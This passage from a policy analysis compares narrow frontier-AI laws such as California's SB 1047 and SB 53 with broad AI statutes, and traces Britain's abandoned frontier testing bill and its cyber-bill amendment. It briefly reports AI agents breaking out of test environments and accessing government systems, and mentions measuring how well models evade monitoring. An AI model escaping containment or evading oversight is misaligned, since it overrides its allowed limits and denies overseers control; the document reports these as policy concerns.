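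| Efficient newcomer: revenue $300m, research $400m, largest model 8 × 10^24 | No | No | No |

The spending test gives the most sensible results in the first three rows. Companies could still argue over which salaries count as "frontier" research, and a state would struggle to check the accounts of a laboratory in China. The test also misses an efficient new company that spends little, even though its model might be as dangerous as those of larger spenders.

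Only a test of what the model can do would catch that company. But a developer cannot know before training whether its model will pass, so investors would be funding a project without knowing which rules would govern it. Measures available earlier are unreliable, including pretraining loss, which records how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan's figures show three successive Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. Kaplan proposes testing the finished model, measuring how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors, and letting outside evaluators see inside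 the laboratory.

A law can use a spending test to tell companies in advance that they must evaluate their models, then use the results to decide which safeguards each model needs. SB 53 moved partly toward this approach in July 2025, when a California State Assembly committee added amendments requiring developers to set capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeded them. Combined with a better test of which companies the law covers, these requirements would fix most of the targeting problem without extending the law to any bank or employer. The law would still miss a newcomer that builds capable models without spending much, unless a regulator could also designate individual companies. Investors tend to dislike that power because they cannot predict how an official will use it.

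### A single rulebook

Supporters of a comprehensive law also argue that it could encourage investment. A company selling a hiring tool in Britain has to work out what data-protection law, equality law and several regulators require of it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused". With one statute and one regulator, a small company could need a good deal less legal advice, and clear rules would give companies less reason to delay investing.

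That holds only if the new statute replaces old rules, and the committee mostly proposes to add to them. It wants stronger protection against automated decisions under the UK's version of the GDPR, so the hiring company would have to follow both that law and the AI bill. Existing regulators would presumably keep their powers over banks, hospitals and employers alongside the new body. A central contact point might still help people who do not know where to complain, but it would not give businesses a single rulebook.

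The research on uncertainty described earlier supports settling the rules, and a short law can do that as well as a long one, perhaps better. According to Rijo, the committee prefers a statute that sets out broad principles and leaves the detail to codes of practice, which officials can update more quickly. A company would then know that it owed "due diligence" long before it knew what that involved. In the earlier investment example, the firm would still be waiting after Parliament had passed the law to learn whether its project would return 130 or 90.

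### Does trust speed adoption?

The other argument about growth is that people will use AI more readily if the law protects them from it. Two submissions to the inquiry make versions of this argument. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission to the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights Inquiry* (2025) argues that basing regulation on human rights law can help build public trust. *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), from the European civil-society group ECNL, links rights to innovation in its title.

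The mechanism is plausible for the loan tool. A borrower who can demand an explanation and an appeal may object less to automated scoring, and a bank that expects fewer complaints may buy the tool sooner. Catastrophic-risk rules for the developer would hardly affect the borrower or the bank. If lack of trust is holding back AI in lending, medicine and hiring, a narrow law would not remove that obstacle.

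The argument gives a reason to expect more investment only if trust also raises use and the extra sales exceed the cost of the rules. There is little direct evidence for either step. Hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots without waiting for a comprehensive law, which suggests that consumers will adopt a useful product they do not fully trust. This is weaker evidence about hospitals and banks, which have more to lose from a mistake. The GDPR offers an indirect test, because it gave Europeans stronger rights over their data. Jin, Leccese and colleagues linked it to a relative fall in some American venture investment, which one would not expect if those rights quickly paid for themselves. However, venture funding is a poor measure of how many people use a product.

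Disclosure could even slow adoption. If a bank must tell every applicant about its AI system, some will ask for a human instead. Supporters can reasonably answer that applicants who object once they know about the system never meaningfully consented to it. That is a good argument for the rule, but it is about fairness and is no reason to expect faster growth.

### What a broad statute has to settle

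A narrow law doesn't need to define artificial intelligence very precisely, because only a few companies train models on the scale it covers. A comprehensive law does need a precise definition. Many lenders have scored borrowers for decades with statistical formulas that fit on one page. If the definition includes those formulas, the law extends beyond AI to ordinary arithmetic. If it excludes them, a bank can escape the new duties by replacing its neural network with an older formula that discriminates just as badly.

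Small companies would also bear more of the cost. The committee wants lighter treatment for low-risk systems, but its examples, according to Rijo, are tools for planning social events, shopping and simple administration. The loan-scoring start-up would probably not qualify. If it has 20 employees who each cost $150,000 a year, a six-month wait for approval before it can sell its product would alone cost $1.5 million in wages. Delay was also the most expensive item in the earlier estimates for frontier developers, but a developer with $50 billion in revenue can survive it.

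Rules can also go out of date quickly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT, and legislators had to work out rules for general-purpose models while negotiating the rest of the Act. Codes of practice would let a British regulator react faster, but would create the uncertainty already described. Compute thresholds also go out of date quickly, as Kaplan's figures show, so this criticism applies to some extent to both kinds of law. However, a legislature can correct one number more easily than a list of high-risk uses, each of which affects an industry.

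The objection that matters most to people worried about severe risks is that a broad bill makes frontier safety wait for everything else. Suppose that a bill contains five disputed parts, covering perhaps facial recognition, copyright, hiring, liability and frontier models, and that legislators have an 80% chance of settling each one within a year. If the disputes are independent and the bill cannot pass until they are all settled, its chance of being ready within the year is

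0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

A bill with only the frontier part would have an 80% chance of passing. Real disputes are not independent, and bundling can also help, since musicians who care about copyright may support a bill whose frontier clauses alone would not interest them. But a legislature that seeks those extra supporters usually has to face their opponents too.

### Is "comprehensive" a reason for delay?

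Some supporters of narrow bills suspect that calls for a comprehensive law are a respectable-sounding way to prevent any law from passing. Politicians can use them that way. Governor Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, but a year later he signed another bill about the largest models. In Britain, plans for a bill on frontier AI became entangled with the dispute over AI and copyright.

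The table compares the time from formal proposal to legal force for eight measures.

| Measure | Scope | Proposed | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Narrow | July 2025, when the frontier duties entered the bill | January 2026 | 6 months |
| New York RAISE Act | Narrow | March 2025 | Due January 2027 | 22 months |
| California SB 1047 | Narrow | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never |
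| Japan's AI promotion law | Broad | February 2025 | September 2025 | 6 months |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Broad | May 2024 | January 2026 | 20 months |
| Colorado's AI Act | Broad | April 2024 | Postponed from February 2026 to at least June 2026 | 26 months or more |
| EU AI Act | Broad | April 2021 | August 2024, with many duties later | 39 months or more |
| Canada's AI and Data Act | Broad | June 2022 | Lapsed January 2025 | Never |

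The slowest laws are broad, which fits the charge, but the starting dates make SB 53 look faster than it was. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced SB 53's frontier duties on 9 July 2025, after California had spent a year arguing over SB 1047. California took 23 months if we count from the introduction of SB 1047, about as long as South Korea. Japan passed a broad law as quickly as California passed its narrow one. The Japanese law relies on cooperation and contains no penalties, while SB 1047, which was narrow but much stricter, never took effect.

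How much a law demands therefore seems to explain its speed at least as well as how much it covers. Eight cases are too few to settle the point, especially as the EU has to reconcile 27 governments and California's legislature works to an annual deadline. Narrow bills can also stall. The British government had still not introduced its promised frontier bill by early December 2026, and Breese reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has since said he will not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He is refusing to legislate at all, so arguments about scope do not address his objection. They can, however, divide the people who want a law. Breese describes British legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm, and a government that prefers to wait will face less pressure from two half-sized campaigns than from a single united one.

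### A narrow law first

An obvious compromise is to pass a narrow law soon and deal with other harms in later bills. The Reason Foundation defends a cautious version. It expects SB 53's frameworks and incident reports to give policymakers the information they need to refine their laws, so they would use the first law partly to learn what a second should contain. In *RTFB*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wants to move faster and supports AB 1, a Californian bill introduced in December 2026, because it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". Mowshowitz also supports SB 27, as do Lifland and colleagues. That bill would limit how much of their computing power the largest developers could devote to frontier research.

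The compromise may leave out people like the rejected loan applicant. California's second round of frontier bills would place more requirements on the same few companies, and none of the provisions just described would help that applicant. Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, wants the protections now, and the committee has reason to fear that if they are postponed, the people in its report will never get them.

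The second round of bills is also some evidence that investors who saw SB 53 as a first step were right. Legislators introduced AB 1 and SB 27 about 14 months after Newsom signed it. Neither bill is law, and the spread of powerful AI systems since 2025 might have led to such bills even without SB 53. Still, developers can no longer assume that California's next AI law will be as mild as SB 53.

A government could reduce that worry by publishing the order of its plans, such as a frontier law this year, followed by amendments to equality and data-protection law on a stated date. Each bill would then need support only from people who cared about its subject, and a dispute over copyright would not delay rules on model testing. But it is difficult to make such a promise believable. Britain's experience since 2024 shows that a promised bill is of little value to either side until someone publishes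 the text.

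## Why did the UK's short frontier AI bill never reach Parliament?

The bill that Britain's Labour Party planned when it took office in July 2024 was narrower than SB 53. The Guardian later reported that it would have required companies to hand over their large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, for testing by the body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Leading developers had already agreed in principle to government testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, so the bill would mostly have made that promise binding. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's planned laws, mentioned requirements for developers of the most powerful models but did not name a bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that legislation would follow in 2025.

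The government never published a draft of the bill, and nobody outside government could tell from its description whether developers would have to wait for AISI's approval before selling a model. This detail matters most to investors because the delay could cost a developer far more than the testing. AISI pays its own testers, so the developer would pay for little beyond the time of the staff who answer the testers' questions.

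### A delay, then a bigger bill

In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that the bill would not appear before the summer. Ministers wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Earlier that month US Vice-President JD Vance had warned a summit in Paris against excessive regulation, and Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration.

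The Guardian's sources had given two separate reasons. One was the fear that a law would put companies off investing, which depends on how much the law would cost them. The other was a foreign policy aim, to align with Washington. That aim could justify delay even if the law cost developers nothing, because an American president might object to any foreign law that singled out American companies and retaliate over trade.

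Copyright then complicated the plan. In December 2024 the government had proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Musicians, authors and film-makers objected, and the House of Lords voted repeatedly to amend an unrelated data bill so that developers would have to disclose which works they had used. The government refused each time. In June 2025, as the dispute over the data bill was ending, Kyle said he would instead bring in a "comprehensive" AI bill in the next parliamentary session, covering copyright as well as safety. This let ministers postpone the copyright argument, but it further delayed the frontier bill, which had already been waiting for Washington. A testing duty for a few companies was now tied to a dispute involving publishers and record labels across the country.

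No comprehensive AI bill followed the next King's Speech, in May 2026. The legislation closest to AI was about computer security. The speech included the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already partway through Parliament. The government also indicated that it would update the Computer Misuse Act 1990, according to DLA Piper's *UK the King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026). Neither measure would have required frontier developers to submit models for testing. In a House of Lords exchange in July, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, one peer described the government's policy as leaving most AI regulation to each industry's existing regulators.

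By September Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. Starmer's government had published neither the short bill nor the comprehensive one, so Burnham's ministers had no text to adopt or amend. They could drop the idea without withdrawing a bill from Parliament.

### Burnham's government

The new government's early signals were mixed. On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. On 23 September, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to the Labour MP Liam Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Within days, Narayan made the remark at Labour's conference about not doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

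According to Breese, the remark reflected Narayan's view that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Narayan said that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model of the usual design there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed, and those that copy material without permission risk being sued by its owners but probably not prosecuted.

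Even if Narayan were right about the law, that would not undermine the case for the original bill. Copyright law may discourage companies from training frontier models in Britain, but British companies mostly use models from California. Labour had proposed testing those models, and where a model was trained does not affect whether it is safe to use in a British hospital.

Two weeks later Narayan sounded more willing to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan said that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. The statement extended a programme in which government security staff had used AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments. It also announced plans to respond when AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, cause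 serious harm. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in the accompanying press release, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

### The amendment to the cyber bill

A week after the statement, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates Britain's 2018 rules on the security of essential services, such as energy, water and health care. Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes it as the first major overhaul of the rules for almost a decade. The bill lets regulators designate a company as a critical supplier if its failure could seriously disrupt an essential service, and the company then has its own security and reporting duties. DLA Piper explains that ministers could also extend the rules to more services by secondary legislation,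 meaning regulations they write under powers in an Act. Parliament can usually approve or reject such regulations but cannot amend them.

Accounts of the AI amendment differ in how much power they attribute to it. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for the government to understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026), a critic, writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. The accounts are compatible because Telecompaper reports ministers' stated purpose, while Smith describes what a later minister might do with the power.

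If an electricity company uses a frontier model to look for faults in its control software, then on Smith's reading regulators could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier. Regulations could then require the developer to test the model and report incidents. The same could happen to a small company whose open-weight model the electricity company had adapted. A frontier developer with no customers in essential services might avoid these requirements, although the largest laboratories are unlikely to.

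The amendment therefore resembles a narrow AI law in the harms it addresses, mainly cyberattacks and loss of control. But it selects companies by who depends on their products instead of by computing power and revenue. That test is sensible for protecting the electricity supply, but it would miss a model that helped someone make a biological weapon if no power station or hospital was involved. The amendment also creates no testing duty by itself. It would allow, but not require, a minister to write something like the 2024 bill, at least for cyber risks.

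This may be less attractive to an investor than a short statute, because a company can work out its duties from SB 53 but cannot know what regulations a future British minister will write. It also cannot know how large the fines would be. For serious breaches, the cyber bill as introduced allows fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the AI regulations used the same limit, a developer with $50 billion in revenue could be fined $2 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. If 3% of that revenue came from Britain, the maximum fine would exceed the developer's annual British sales.

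Smith also objects to how little time Parliament had. The House of Commons had finished its main debates on the bill by 16 June (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2025), four months before the AI amendment appeared. MPs would first see the new power when the bill returned from the Lords. A separate frontier bill would have gone through every stage in both houses, giving companies far longer to argue for clearer limits.

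### The committee's ten gaps

Byrne chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which took evidence on AI safety on 13 October. According to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded. Five weeks later the committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which compares five approaches to regulating digital risks, identifies ten gaps in Britain's protection, and devotes a chapter to preventing harm.

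The business committee's economic argument is that Britain will gain most from AI by spreading its use through the economy, which will not happen if customers do not trust it. The committee points to AI agents that have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. The evidence that trust speeds adoption is thin, as it was for the human rights committee's similar argument, but the business committee focuses much more on frontier developers. The table compares the committee's ten gaps with SB 53 to show how much a British copy of the Californian law would achieve.

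| Gap the committee identifies | Would a law like SB 53 fill it? |
|---|---|
| Definition of harms and acceptable risks | Partly: it defines catastrophic risk, but each company decides how much is acceptable |
| Statutory power to obtain models | No |
| Independent verification of safety claims | No |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Partly: developers report on risks from internal use |
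| Safety evidence before release | Mostly: developers publish summaries |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Yes |
| Power to stop | No |
| Safeguards for irreversible release, such as open weights | No |
| Liability and redress | No: the state can fine a developer, but victims get no new right to compensation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes |

SB 53 would leave half of the gaps unfilled, including the second. Labour's 2024 plan would have filled that one, and could have helped with the third and fifth because AISI would have had its own results to compare with the company's. The committee's agenda is therefore much stricter than either SB 53 or Labour's plan, although it concerns mostly the same companies. Investors would probably care most about the power to stop a model, because such an order could remove a company's main product from sale, while reporting duties add to its costs.

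The committee published this list a month after the government tabled its cyber amendment, but still counted the lack of a statutory power to obtain models as a gap. It was evidently not satisfied with the amendment's power, which depends on regulations for essential services that have not been written.

Pressure on the government grew after the report. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told senior MPs on 30 November that AISI had written to warn that companies were using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this was speeding up development, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham responded by urging countries to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, then called for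 testing before release to become the norm.

### Reynolds's answer and Byrne's reply

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. His reason was that Britain might lose access to the models, leaving customers unable to buy the best products. Constantin adds that officials feared a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American tools. In early 2025, ministers had reportedly feared instead that companies would build fewer laboratories and data centres in Britain.

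Reynolds also doubted that a British law would work, saying that passing one would not simply make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) explains that Britain is limited in what it can achieve alone because companies in the United States and China do most of the frontier development.

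Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries routinely do this with other products. A car must meet British safety standards to be sold there, whether it was made in Britain or Japan. For models on the British market, Byrne's answer to Reynolds's doubt about effectiveness is convincing.

This argument is less convincing for models that a developer has not put on sale. AISI's warning was about AI that companies use in their own laboratories to build its successors. Britain could make good conduct in those laboratories a condition of selling in the UK, but it would struggle to check compliance. A company could keep its most dangerous model for internal use and submit only a weaker one.

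Byrne's reply also makes Reynolds's fear about access more relevant, because a company can give up the British market instead of complying. Whether the rule would work and whether it would drive products away both depend on how much developers want British customers.

### How good was the investment argument?

The evidence for the original fear is weak, though figures from the years without a law cannot disprove it. In January 2025, while the short bill was still government policy, companies announced £14 billion of investment in British AI infrastructure, mostly data centres. In September 2025, while Kyle's comprehensive bill was still officially planned, Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal during Trump's state visit. American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, including £22 billion from Microsoft. The prospect of a law evidently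 did not prevent these announcements. But most of the money was for data centres, so the announcements are weak evidence about investment in laboratories or start-ups.

The totals also overstate new investment. Microsoft's commitment covered four years, and about half of it was for running its British operations rather than for building. A company can also scale back an announced project without saying whether the cause was regulation, electricity prices or weak demand.

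Investment in AI companies is a better measure for start-ups, but it does not settle the question either. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in Britain at $3.8 billion in 2023 and $4.5 billion in 2024, a rise of about a fifth. US investment rose by 62% over the same period, from $67.2 billion to $109.1 billion. An opponent of regulation could argue that Labour's promise of a bill held Britain back in 2024, and a supporter could answer that investment grew despite the promise. These figures are not enough to tell who is right, because a single deal can swing the British total. Wayve, a self-driving car company, raised $1.05 billion in May 2024, more than that year's entire increase.

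A more basic problem is that these figures cannot show how the bill would have affected investment, because they only cover Britain without it. They also don't show how investment would have gone with no law in prospect, since investors expected one for most of the period. A short bill passed in 2024 might have lowered investment because of the testing duty, or raised it because companies knew the rules, and the figures are consistent with both.

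### How good is the access argument?

Reynolds's argument is stronger than the one about investment, because withholding a product is easier than moving a laboratory. But Britain accounts for a little over 3% of world economic output, so the earlier assumption that a large developer might have $1.5 billion of British sales is reasonable. If a new model would raise those sales by 20%, a three-month wait for tests would cost the developer $75 million in sales, assuming it kept selling the old model in the meantime. Leaving Britain would cost it $1.5 billion a year, so on these figures the company would delay the launch rather than leave.

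Late releases can still harm British customers. A bank that gets a better model three months after its American rivals is at a disadvantage, and a software company that must defend itself against attackers who already have the model may be in danger. But ministers could avoid much of the delay by designing the duty well. AISI already examines some models before their worldwide release, and if the law set a firm deadline before the planned launch, British customers would not have to wait.

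Smaller developers are more likely to leave, since their British sales might not cover the cost of compliance. Britain could prevent this by exempting companies with low British sales, though a very capable model from a small company would then go untested.

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction. Britain had no frontier AI law, though, so any friction behind its figure must have come from other rules, such as data protection, or from companies treating Europe as a single region. The EU has a comprehensive AI statute, but even if that caused the whole difference between the two rates, it would account for only four more late or missing releases in every hundred. Britain might do worse under the same rules because its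 market is smaller, but a testing duty alone would require much less of developers than the EU statute does. The percentages also combine delays with refusals to launch, which affect customers very differently.

Officials have better grounds for worrying about AISI's early access. A law could require a developer to submit a model it meant to sell in Britain, but it could not easily require an American company to show AISI an unfinished model, explain its safeguards or share research. Those depend on cooperation, and a company that felt it was dealing with a regulator might share only the finished model and communicate through a lawyer. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, and much of their value to the government comes from learning about dangers before anyone else in Britain does.

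Voluntary access has its own weaknesses. Google told Time magazine in 2025 that it had given AISI its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent weeks working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to models before release. The talks succeeded, and AISI began testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the government had needed to negotiate to keep its access even though Britain had no frontier AI law, so avoiding legislation had not made the arrangement secure.

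Washington's part in those talks suggests a more serious version of Reynolds's argument. A developer that wanted to keep its British customers might still have to withhold a model if the US government told it to. If American officials saw a British testing law as an attack on American companies, the commercial calculation above would not matter much. The Tech Prosperity Deal gives some idea of how this might work. The two governments agreed to cooperate on AI, including through AISI and its American counterpart, but the deal was a memorandum with no legal force. In December 2025 Washington suspended work on it, and press reports attributed this to wider trade disputes, including Britain's digital services tax and food standards.

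That episode supports Reynolds in one respect, since it shows that the United States will use technology cooperation to pressure Britain on policy. It also shows that Britain can lose this cooperation over matters unrelated to AI law. Refusing to legislate removes one possible cause of a dispute but leaves Britain dependent on American goodwill.

Reynolds's position is also hard to reconcile with the cyber amendment. If requiring American developers to test their models would endanger access, giving ministers the power to require it should be risky too, particularly with large fines attached. Ministers may believe that a power they rarely use will worry Washington less than a duty that applies to every release. If they are right, the obstacle to Labour's original bill was how ministers would use it, and they could have written a short bill letting AISI request a model only when it had specific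 grounds for concern.

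## What happened when California and New York passed laws for frontier developers?

Most predictions that a California AI law would drive investment away were about SB 1047, which never took effect. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), it would have covered a model if training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have had the same duties as its original developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

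Before training a model, a developer needed strong protection against its theft, a written safety plan that an outsider could check, and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or help cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 it would also have to hire an independent auditor every year.

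Only California's Attorney General could sue under these provisions. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For computing that cost $1 billion, those limits would be $100 million and $300 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages. The bill voided contract terms that passed this liability to customers, a practice that Britain's human rights committee later objected to. It also made affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying.

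### What opponents predicted

NVCA (2024), the trade association for American venture capital firms, told Governor Newsom that failing to address its concerns would "drive investment to other tech hubs both inside and outside the U.S." It blamed uncertainty, compliance costs and liability, but gave no figures. OpenAI (2024) warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state, and repeated Representative Zoe Lofgren's fear that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. Researchers at Californian universities predicted, in a statement reported by CalChamber (2024), that the bill would weaken the state's position as a global AI hub.

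Wiener responded that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is mostly fair. OpenAI did not argue that the testing or shutdown duties were too expensive. It objected to a state agency and a state prosecutor handling national security risks, and wanted federal rules instead. A federal law with the same duties would cost a developer just as much, but it would remove any reason to move from California to Texas.

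The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), then an investor in nearly 100 AI developers, made a much more detailed case that the bill would soon cover start-ups. Two of its figures do not support that claim. It noted that many AI start-ups had raised more than $100 million to train their models, but the bill's threshold was based on the computing cost of a single model. It also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and expected the number to at least triple within a year. That threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, but the firm counted all the computing used to train each model. Wiener (2024) wrote in July that no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations, so start-ups did not yet have a covered model to fine-tune.

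Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger argument when it complained that officials could change the compute threshold starting in 2027. NVCA says that venture funds usually last ten to fifteen years, so an investor in 2024 would have owned a company through many such changes. However, the statute set the $100 million minimum cost, so officials could not lower it.

The firm also attacked an earlier draft's requirements that company officers certify risks under penalty of perjury and that a safety plan provide "reasonable assurance" against dangerous models. Legislators later removed the perjury clause and softened the second requirement to reasonable care.

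### Would moving have helped?

Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the idea that companies would flee California a "tired argument", because the bill would still apply to businesses that served Californians from elsewhere. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill did not mention doing business in California, and that courts presume a state's law does not apply outside its borders. The definition of a developer in the later text still depends only on what the company has trained. A court would probably still have let California regulate models sold to Californians, as it regulates other products, so a company that wanted Californian customers would have gained little by moving.

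A laboratory that sold nothing could have gained more by leaving California. Andreessen Horowitz noted that the bill covered developers who never commercialised their models. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, planned to sell no product until it had built superintelligence. It had offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, so Tel Aviv was an obvious place to move.

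In early September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision, Safe Superintelligence announced that it had raised $1 billion from investors including Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI was negotiating a funding round during the same weeks, and announced on 2 October, three days after the veto, that it had raised $6.6 billion. Investors may have expected a veto, and companies raising such sums can afford lawyers more easily than a small start-up can. But the prospect of a strict law did not stop two prominent opponents of the bill, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, from investing or raising money in California.

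The Andreessen Horowitz letter also cited Apple's new campus in North Carolina and Tesla's move to Texas as evidence about California's general reputation, but neither was a response to an AI law. Its examples of Apple and Meta withholding AI products from the European Union were closer to what Lofgren feared, but an article the firm cited linked Apple's decision to the EU's competition rules for large technology companies.

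### Open models

Meta, which publishes the weights of many of its models, said the bill imposed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required companies to meet standards that did not exist (Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open-source AI, shared the bill's goals but wanted changes to protect open development. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued that the bill would stifle open-source work and damage academic research.

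Wiener answered that the shutdown duty did not apply to copies outside a developer's control, and legislators amended the bill to make this clear. He also pointed to the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning as a response to the open-source community's concerns (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

These changes dealt with the shutdown duty but left a more serious problem for open models. The safety plan had to cover how other people might alter a model after release, including by removing its safeguards. Since nobody can recall published weights, a cautious company might have kept a powerful model closed. Supporters could reasonably reply that if strangers could cheaply modify a model to give advice on weapons, the law should discourage publishing it.

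Start-ups would have kept the open models they already used, but future models were at risk. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models at the time, took about 4 × 10^25 operations to train, well below the threshold.

Meta's complaint about missing standards was also reasonable. A developer had to take "reasonable care", but it had no accepted way to check in advance whether a court would agree that it had. Investors would still have faced uncertainty after the law passed.

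Supporters argued that SB 1047 would help innovation in the long run. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wrote in Fortune that it would encourage safety research (Bengio, 2024). Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, wanted "legislation with real teeth", according to a California State Senate press release. Wiener added that a disaster could destroy public trust and with it the industry's freedom to experiment. Supporters had no estimate of how much the bill would reduce the risk of a disaster.

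### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objections were about which models it covered (Newsom, 2024). He also warned that the bill might curtail innovation, but he did not predict that companies would leave. He attributed California's lead in AI to its universities, workforce and intellectual freedom, which would be hard for a company to find elsewhere.

Newsom wrote that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That objection supports covering more models. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it for critical decisions or with sensitive data, which is an argument for lighter duties on low-risk uses. A law that based its duties on how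 people used AI, as much of the EU's AI Act does, could meet both objections.

The second objection is weak for the harms that SB 1047 addressed. A model that answers customers' questions about parcels may also be able to write malicious software, and the parcel company's harmless purpose will not stop someone from using the model for that. It makes sense to test such a model once, before release. The use matters much more for a loan or a medical diagnosis, but SB 1047 was not about those.

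In his veto message, Newsom said that California needed safety rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and pointed to more than a dozen bills on specific risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days. He did not ask the legislature for a comprehensive law. He then commissioned a group of experts to advise on frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of its three leaders.

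Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, even though its revenue threshold means it covers fewer companies. If his main worry had been dangerous small models, he would have had even more reason to veto SB 53. The main difference between the bills is how much they require, so the veto is best understood as a rejection of SB 1047's strictness and thin evidence. Supporters of a comprehensive law could usefully quote Newsom, but his signing of SB 53 did little to help their case.

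### What SB 53 requires

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". The table shows what Wiener and the legislature gave up.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the full duties | Any that trained a model above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Those that trained a model above 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in revenue |
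| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Developer decides and publishes a summary of its assessment |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |
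| Operators of large computing clusters | Must check customers who could train a covered model | No duties |

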